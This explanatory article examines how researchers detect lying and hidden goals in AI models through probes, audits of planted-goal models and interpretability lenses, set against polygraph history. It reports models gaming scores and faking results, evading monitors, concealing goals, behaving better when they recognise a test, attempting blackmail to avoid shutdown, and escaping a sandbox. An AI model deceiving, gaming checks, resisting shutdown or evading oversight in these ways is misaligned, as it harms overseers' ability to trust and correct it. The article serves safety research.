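The probes may also not have been detecting lies at all. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored its instructions and given the right answer, yet the probes scored these just as highly as the real lies. They may have been detecting an intention to deceive, but Kumar thinks they were more likely detecting the instruction to deceive. That could still help to spot a model that someone has told to mislead people, but it would be of little use for a model that nobody has told to lie.

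### Lies in the same words as honest answers

Al Zami and colleagues tried to build a detector that would not need examples of each kind of lie. They had models play deceptive and honest characters and recorded the average activations for each character. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives a direction, d, and a response's score is how far its activations point that way:

$$d = \text{mean}_{\text{deceptive}} - \text{mean}_{\text{honest}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

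The denominator is the length of d. On Llama, this method averaged 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat such probes on Mistral and Gemma, but did worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). Getting Qwen to play its characters much more consistently made little difference.

Another analysis covered only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The direction from the characters scored 0.721, within the range for random directions. Its better results on the full set of knowledge questions had mostly come from detecting the wording of a denial.

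They then tried to measure knowledge instead, by writing 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and making it deny knowing the answer to all of them. The difference in activations between the two sets gave a second direction. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both better than random directions. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even in the successful tests, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may have partly reflected differences between the questions rather than what the model knew.

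Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors on four models, using strict thresholds that flagged only 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

### The labelling problem

These scores mean little unless researchers have labelled the lies correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

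One difficulty is distinguishing planned deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent might think. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have been concealing its bias on purpose, or it may have picked up a rewarded habit without representing the monitor. Researchers would have to change the situation in many small ways to find out.

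Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. One prompt in MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent standing to attention with adrenaline in his veins. MASK's rules would label the answer dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no, though the question itself may have made them suspicious.

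A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then struggled to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK role when told to stop role-playing. The researchers concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken when it claimed to be Qwen, but comparing that claim with its usual answer would have marked it as a lie.

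Hopkins and colleagues had the same problem with their data. About 25 percent of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. They suspect that some of their detectors learned surface features of particular settings, such as agreeing with a user.

Researchers can look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, that is strong evidence that it is lying. But researchers who test a detector only on such cases can't tell whether it would catch lies that the model didn't spell out. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down.

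Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception. They object that nobody could demonstrate this without reliable examples, and a company would need such evidence before pausing a model's release because of a detector's result.

Correct labels matter less if the detector is used for a more modest purpose. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general could help auditors search for hidden goals, even if it does not strictly detect lies. They call this the "weak hope". The "strong hope" is that a detector could support, for example, 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. For that, researchers need to know what the model believes.

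### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to produce examples of lying with better evidence that the models were in fact lying. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 new ones from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

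For each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, collected the model's responses and lightly edited them. They kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. They removed the prompt and trained the model on those responses, so that it behaved the same way without being told to.

One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that she is female and chooses the feminine "je suis allée". When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then denies it. Using the belief in one task and denying it in another is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone. On new tasks where gender mattered, the gender models built on the older base model acted on the belief in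 60 percent of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78 percent.

The team tested several detectors on these models and on ordinary instructed lies. They included one of their own, the Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations as it answers yes or no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The median results for the two Qwen models were:

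| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, instructed lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe still gave many lies higher scores than honest answers, but a threshold based on ordinary answers was at the wrong level for these models.

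To find out whether training had caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues prompted models without that training to keep the same secret about gender. The 2025 probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they apparently could not detect this kind of lie in the first place. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the training had weakened it.

The best detector was another language model that read the chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had chosen responses whose reasoning revealed the secret.

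All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when tested on instructed lies, across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. But the researchers did not test whether this also held for trained lies, and none of their models had learned to evade a detector. Kumar reports that in a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner, training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance while the model continued to deceive. Nobody had checked whether a new probe trained on the altered model could detect the deception.

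All such tests have a limit that better model organisms would not remove. Researchers must establish what a model believes before they can label its answer a lie, and establishing this is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore test detectors only on lies they already know how to expose in at least one setting. If a model never revealed its beliefs, they would have no grounds for including its lies in the test.

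## Searching a model's internals for hidden goals

At best, a lie detector shows that a model knowingly said something false. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know, much more broadly, whether it is concealing any aim. A model could pursue such an aim without lying, for example by slanting its advice. The aim might also affect only certain users or subjects, so an auditor could question the model at length and never come across it.

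Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag that model's denial, because the denial would be sincere. However, they also argue that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goal in many situations to follow one plan across separate conversations without getting caught.

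Researchers practise finding hidden goals on model organisms, which are models deliberately given such goals. In this kind of alignment audit, investigators receive a model without being told what is wrong with it. They talk to it and, depending on their access, search its training data and internal calculations.

### A planted goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model they studied had learned that reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, had a fixed set of biases. One bias favoured responses that recommended bottled water, and another favoured recipes with chocolate. The model catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Anthropic researchers later reused the model and described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form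 a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was, and three succeeded. The teams' level of access seems to have mattered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights (its parameters) and training data found the goal, while the team that could only send the model prompts and read its replies did not.

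One team's failure isn't enough to show how much the extra access helped. Training data is also unusually revealing when someone has planted the goal, because it contains the material used to plant it. A goal that arose by accident might not leave such obvious evidence.

People can attempt an exercise like this only once, because afterward they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). The agent used interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a model's activations represent, and hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by testing the model. The team said it was also using its agents to help audit new models such as Claude 4.

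### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invented citations about AI safety, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only praise.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a summary of the work that the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9 percent. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The stronger method cut confessions to 1 or 2 percent.

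The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
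| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role, in which it had learned not to reveal its hidden goal. None of them involves looking inside the model. They helped only when a second AI system wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, its success rate stayed at about 35 percent.

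User sampling, which has a model write messages as if it were a user, exposed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. The model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The mentions of Anthropic were left over from the training conversations, so the method might not work as well on a goal that nobody had planted.

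Tools that read or alter activations gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they made the agent slightly worse. The agent did worst on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, with an average success rate of 22.2 percent. No tool beat ordinary chat on those models by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors can't know which of these groups a real model would resemble, so the 58 percent in the table is a poor guide to how often an audit of a real model would succeed.

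The agent also missed clues in its tools' output. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable investigator might miss fewer clues and spend less time on false confessions.

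A more basic limit is that every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the agent knew it. The success rates therefore resemble sensitivity, and the benchmark has no matching false positive rate. An attempt could succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones, but an auditor of a real model would not know whether any of the ten was right.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because a short round of extra training makes a compact change to a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this by comparing the weights before and after the extra training to isolate the main direction of change. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training would probably be mixed up with everything else the model had learned.

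### What the Jacobian lens reads

The July 2026 paper introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. To build it, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter those at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

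Here h is the list of activations, ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the token and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging keeps what an activation generally disposes the model to say and removes the peculiarities of any one prompt. To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, W, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score:

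$$\text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm function rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The readout is the list of words with the highest scores.

Suppose the model must complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). This suggests that the readout detects information the model uses, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe that may detect information the model never uses.

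The researchers then tried the lens on the model with the bottled water bias. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its responses, even when the question was simple arithmetic. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted goal. But the researchers already knew the goal and were looking for those two words. An auditor who did not know it could easily have overlooked them among ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant".

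They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens's readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Safety training made these words less frequent but did not eliminate them. The lens showed no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor using it would have had to test the model on coding requests to find the problem.

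Readouts can also be ambiguous. The word "fake" in a readout seems to have meant suspicion of someone else when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results, the model's own deception when Claude Opus 4.6 invented a software bug, and recognition of a test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that researchers had staged. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so the researchers had to work out the meaning from the context.

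*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also acknowledges that the standard lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and that some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Models do many routine things, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, without relying on the representations that the lens reads, and a harmful habit might become just as automatic.

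### Interpretability in assessments of released models

The incident with the false search results comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, the report published with the model that describes its safety tests. An auditing agent gave the model made-up search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these results and described made-up progress in interpretability instead. The readout contained "injection" and "fraud" as well as "fake", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. That would explain why it ignored the results, but not why it made up progress in interpretability.

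Other examples come from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that recorded the score. The readout contained "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another case, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling anyone, and the readout contained "hiding" and "secret".

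In both cases, someone reading the full transcript could have seen what the model did. The lens adds evidence that the model did it knowingly, which helps distinguish deception from a mistake. But these are selected examples, and they don't show how often the same words appear while a model is doing honest work.

The researchers also gave the lens to an AI investigator and had it judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. But the correct answers came from an earlier study that used those autoencoders, so the result shows that the two tools often agree, though both could be wrong.

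The researchers recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that people should review. They explicitly do not claim that monitoring it would be sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. Assessors who use such tools can therefore report the warning signs they find, but finding none is much weaker evidence.

### Written reasoning

Auditors can also use a model's chain of thought as evidence, which is easier to understand because it consists of full sentences. When Sonnet 4.5 writes that a scenario is "clearly a test of my ethics", auditors don't have to guess what it means, as they would with the single word "fake".

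A model's written reasoning doesn't fully show how it reaches its answer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, then gave 48 as its final answer. Models can also leave things out of what they write. When researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, it went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases, while the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readout.

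Auditors may be less able to rely on written reasoning in future. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. When a model's reasoning reveals less, finding nothing wrong in it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with the model.

Looking inside the model may not fully make up for this, because the J-lens finds concepts that the model could put into words. If a model has a goal that it can't report, as Cooney and colleagues think possible, that goal might not appear in either its written reasoning or the lens readout.

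### When a model recognises a test

Auditors who rely on a model's behaviour also face the problem of evaluation awareness. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

The July 2026 paper measured this effect in a scenario designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, but in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the activation patterns for 28 words and word fragments connected with testing and artificiality, such as "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

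The suppression may have affected the model's reasoning in other ways, because the list included general words like "fake" and "sham". In most of the altered runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused, on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. Its original good behaviour therefore did not depend entirely on recognising the test, but recognising it seems to have helped.

A rough calculation shows how this weakens a clean result. When something never happens in n independent runs, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Those runs then reveal nothing about how it behaves otherwise. If a is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, the limit becomes:

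$$\text{upper limit} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

If the model recognises the test in none of 180 clean runs, the limit is about 1.7 percent. If it recognises the test in 71 percent of them, only about 52 runs are informative and the limit rises to nearly 6 percent. The limit would be higher still if the model sometimes recognised the test without writing that it had. If it recognised every test, even thousands of clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

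Training can worsen evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the measured rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. In more recent automated audits of Opus 4.6, researchers used natural-language autoencoders to look for awareness that the model didn't express. They checked about 94,000 points at which the model was about to reply and flagged 198 of them, or 0.2 percent. These percentages aren't comparable because they come from different models and tests and count different things.

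The researchers also built a simple score from the lens by comparing the words "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words. The score separated the flagged points from a sample of the others with an accuracy index of 0.853. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. This suggests that developers can reduce evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic. Even so, 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than Anthropic employees' ordinary conversations with Claude.

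### What outside auditors need

Most of these methods require access that only the developer has. The best tools in AuditBench don't look inside the model, but even they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window allows. Companies are reluctant to give outsiders more access because it could expose trade secrets and private data.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps in detecting lies. They trained small classifiers on instructed lies and honest answers from four language models. Some classifiers could use only the reply and the probabilities of its words, while others could also use the activations at one or more layers. The average accuracy index depended on both access and the number of labelled transcripts:

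| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations at one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped more than having 30 times as much data. Access to more layers helped very little, as did larger classifiers. At least for this task, a company might therefore be able to give auditors most of the benefit without giving them access to the whole model.

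But as in earlier studies, the benefit was largely limited to the kinds of lies in the training data. With full access and the most data, the accuracy index averaged 0.99 on those lies and 0.67 on new kinds. More data often made results on the new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the classifiers learned details specific to the original lies. Goyal and colleagues did not test searching for a hidden goal, where the auditor may have no labelled examples.

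Outside auditors also need to know that the answers they receive come from the model they are auditing. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues used small yes-or-no classifiers to simulate a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the predictions detected the substitution no better than chance, however much data they had. Those who could see activations did better, because the activations contained traces of the original input.

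The inquiry into an incident at OpenAI shows how limited investigators' access can be. In July 2026 the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could study what the main model involved had done, but they were not allowed to query it and so could not test what it might do next.

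## Which polygraph lessons apply to AI systems

Polygraph examiners can't read the thoughts of the people they test, but AI developers can at least record every calculation inside a model. Some hope that inspecting these calculations will one day show whether a model can be trusted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for this in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies models' internals, argued the same year that inspection would never be reliable enough to settle the question.

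### Amodei's "brain scan"

Developers set the conditions in which a model learns, but they don't design its inner workings and often can't explain its choices. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this makes deception hard to rule out. He compares questioning a model to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The answers may reveal something, but they are least reliable on the most important question, whether the model is deceptive.

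Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it and then scan again, as doctors do with an MRI. Because the scan would be independent of the training that shaped the model's behaviour, it might still reveal flaws in a model that had learned to appear well behaved.

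In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that someone who understood how a model worked could in principle predict its behavior in situations that nobody can stage. Similarly, opening a watch that ticks normally today may reveal a weakness that will stop it next month. This is his best argument, because it addresses a problem that polygraph screening never solved. Agencies had to predict spying from past conduct without a good theory connecting the two. A detailed understanding of how a model works could provide that theory.

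Nobody has such an account yet. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had identified over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the share found would be 3 percent or less. He bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect "most model problems" by 2027. He also feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before such a tool was ready.

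Amodei's later essays give inspection a smaller role. By January 2026 Anthropic was using inspection to audit new models before release, but Amodei called it one of several independent ways to make them safe. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

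### Nanda's doubts

Nanda used to think that inspecting a model's internals was the only realistic way to be sure of it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that people who held this view, including himself, rightly distrusted a model's behaviour but overlooked equally serious problems with reading its internals.

The most serious of these is the difficulty of proving a negative. Finding signs of deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed them. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model before they could rule deception out. A model seems to contain a huge collection of odd rules of thumb and half-learned patterns alongside its tidier parts. He guesses that any important capacity for deception would be in the tidier parts, but he can't be sure. He is also not very confident in his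 forecast, partly because AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves.

In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny components it was meant to explain. The suggestion is sound in principle, but researchers are far from being able to try it.

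In September 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that promising a model would never deceive anyone was like guaranteeing that "this human will never betray you". He thought no method could provide such a guarantee. He was still enthusiastic about probes, which need little enough computing power to run every time someone uses a model. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to safety problems on which it could measure progress. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple changes to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

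Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A scan that found most problems would meet Amodei's goal for 2027 but fall well short of the guarantee that Nanda thinks is impossible. Both also expect inspection to be better at exposing a bad model than at clearing a good one. Amodei thinks inspection is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and Nanda thinks a failure to find such evidence reveals little. Companies still have to decide how much a clean result should count when they consider releasing a model.

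### Where the comparison holds

The polygraph's basic weakness is that loyal people's hearts also race. Probes have a similar problem, since they may respond to an instruction to lie or to a role the model is playing. An 80,000 Hours interviewer had read that a probe Nanda's team studied could detect harmful intentions 99.9 percent of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but less impressive than it sounded. The probe detected that the user had asked for something harmful, not that the model intended harm.

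AI researchers, however, have begun to test rival explanations of what their instrument measures, a step the National Research Council found missing from polygraph research. Before collecting any data, Kumar wrote down four explanations and what each predicted. One was that deception probes measure a model's uncertainty about its next word. If so, the probe's scores should have had a correlation above 0.8 with that uncertainty, and removing the uncertainty's influence should have lowered the accuracy index by more than 0.10. The strongest correlation was 0.454, and the index fell by 0.004 at most.

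Kumar also rejected the idea that a single direction in the activations captures all deception. Probes limited to one dimension had an accuracy index of 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five dimensions scored at least 0.91. These experiments ruled out two simple explanations, but they don't establish what the probes detect.

Researchers also train detectors mainly on lies they have instructed models to tell, much as polygraph studies rely on mock crimes. Kumar planned to include another kind of deception, in which models deliberately fail tests of their abilities, but dropped it because the models rarely did this when instructed to.

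More natural examples have started to appear. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had found dangerous deception arising without somewhat artificial training. In January 2026 he described an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments. Developers told a model not to cheat in environments where it could, and after it cheated it began to behave destructively in other ways. He interprets this as the model deciding that it was a "bad person". Such cases could make tests of detectors more realistic, but, as with known spies, researchers can only collect the cases that somebody noticed.

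The word "loyal" is also as vague for a model as it is for an employee. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 quietly replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, one auditor might have called it deception and another a helpful correction. Inspection should work better for explaining a particular incident than for finding any undesirable aim, because investigators start with a known event, as examiners do in a specific-incident test. For example, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself, and concluded that it was merely confused.

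Security agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds partly because they needed their staff, and AI companies may have a similar incentive because they need products to sell. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed his rules. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

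Anthropic's chief executive proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. They could examine a model during training and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Outside access would make a bad result harder to hide, but someone would still have to decide how bad a result must be to stop a release. If the company decides after seeing the score, it can choose a threshold that its model passes.

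A pass can also make people less careful, as it did when CIA investigators thought Ames had "a clean bill of health". One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* worried that developers would believe their methods caught everything and make decisions on that basis. After a clean inspection, a company might supervise a model less or give it access to more systems. If the inspection had missed something, the model could then do more harm than if nobody had inspected it.

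### Why models are easier to test

Ames had four days to get used to a troublesome question before his second session in 1991. But a tester can restore an AI model to its exact state before the first question, with no memory of the session, then change one detail and ask again. Two methods that Nanda suggests also have no counterpart in polygraph testing. One is to question many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers and look for inconsistencies. The other is to edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it.

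Researchers can also plant hidden aims in models, whereas polygraph researchers could not create real spies. But planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones, and Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has examples of the most important case, a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own. Researchers usually substitute a contest in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. Unlike most polygraph experiments, this at least tests a detector against people trying to beat it.

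False positives also do less harm to individuals, because nobody loses a career when a model wrongly fails. A company can keep the model off the market while investigators spend months on it. It also releases far fewer models than an agency has employees, so it can investigate every failure. But each false alarm delays a product while competitors release theirs, which gives the company a financial reason to choose a lenient threshold, even though a strict one would treat nobody unfairly.

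### Why models are harder to test

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a flaw that an inspection misses in one copy will be in all of them. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being a spy. It should expect about 200 spies, with 9,800 loyal colleagues who might notice them. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model with a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, there is a 98 percent chance that no copy is disloyal and a 2 percent chance that they all are. In practice the outcome is less uniform, because copies may behave differently in different situations.

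Using another company's model for monitoring may not solve this. Amodei points out that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few underlying models.

A spy might practise for a polygraph a few times, but training adjusts a model over and over. If developers reward a low score on a lie detector, training will reinforce any change that lowers the score, whether it reduces deception or only makes it harder to detect. Amodei therefore says companies should be very hesitant to train their released models on what inspection finds, and he compares inspection to an exam whose questions must stay secret.

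He also warns against using the results too often to guide changes in training. Each time developers inspect a model, change its training and inspect it again, a little information about the test leaks into the model. This happens more slowly than if they trained on the score directly, but later results still become weaker evidence.

Deterrence, which depends on belief in the test, may not carry over well either. Nanda hopes that a mix of imperfect methods would make deception riskier for an AI system. This assumes that the system would respond to the risk of getting caught, but a capable model may have learned from published research how often these detectors fail.

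### What a pass would be worth

The formula for updating the odds after a polygraph also works for an AI model. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, meaning that it conceals an aim its developers did not intend. Nobody knows the real figure, but 10 percent is far higher than the proportion of spies in any plausible workforce. If the tests are equally accurate, a failed result is therefore much more likely to be correct for the model than for an employee.

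The first two rows below use the National Research Council's example of a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The third describes a better test with a strict threshold:

| Test | Disloyal models caught | Loyal models failed | Chance of disloyalty after a pass | Chance of disloyalty after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index 0.90, suspicious threshold | 80% | 16% | 2.6% | 36% |
| Index 0.90, friendly threshold | 20% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 85% |
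| Index 0.98, strict threshold | 99% | 28% | 0.15% | 28% |

The friendly test hardly changes the original 10 percent. The strict test reduces it to about 1 in 650 but fails 28 percent of loyal models. A test would need an accuracy index of about 0.9995 to reduce it to 1 in 1,000 while failing only 1 percent of loyal models.

The result also depends heavily on how likely disloyalty was thought to be before the test. A pass under the suspicious threshold lowers a 1 percent chance of disloyalty to 0.24 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 19 percent. Two people who agree on a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether a model that passed it is safe to release.

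The calculation also assumes that the test works as well on real disloyalty as on the examples researchers used to measure its accuracy. If the strict test catches 99 percent of planted aims but only 50 percent of those that arise on their own, a model that passes has a 7.2 percent chance of being disloyal instead of 0.15 percent. A threshold set on older models may be wrong for a new one, as Cooney and colleagues found when they tested detectors on models trained to lie.

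Retesting a model until it passes also weakens the result. Suppose a company uses the suspicious threshold and, whenever a model fails, makes a small change and tests it again, for up to five tests in all. If the changes affect the score at random but leave the hidden aim intact, a disloyal model has a 67 percent chance of passing. Almost every loyal model will pass as well. A model that passes would then have a 7 percent chance of being disloyal, compared with 2.6 percent if the company had tested it only once. An outside evaluator would therefore need to know how many times the model had failed as well as its final score.

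A second kind of test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If a model passes two tests, each with an accuracy index of 0.90 and a suspicious threshold, the chance that it is disloyal falls to about 0.6 percent when their mistakes are independent, but stays at 2.6 percent when they always make the same mistakes. This supports Nanda's view that inspecting a model's internals is worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than studying behaviour, as long as it makes different mistakes.

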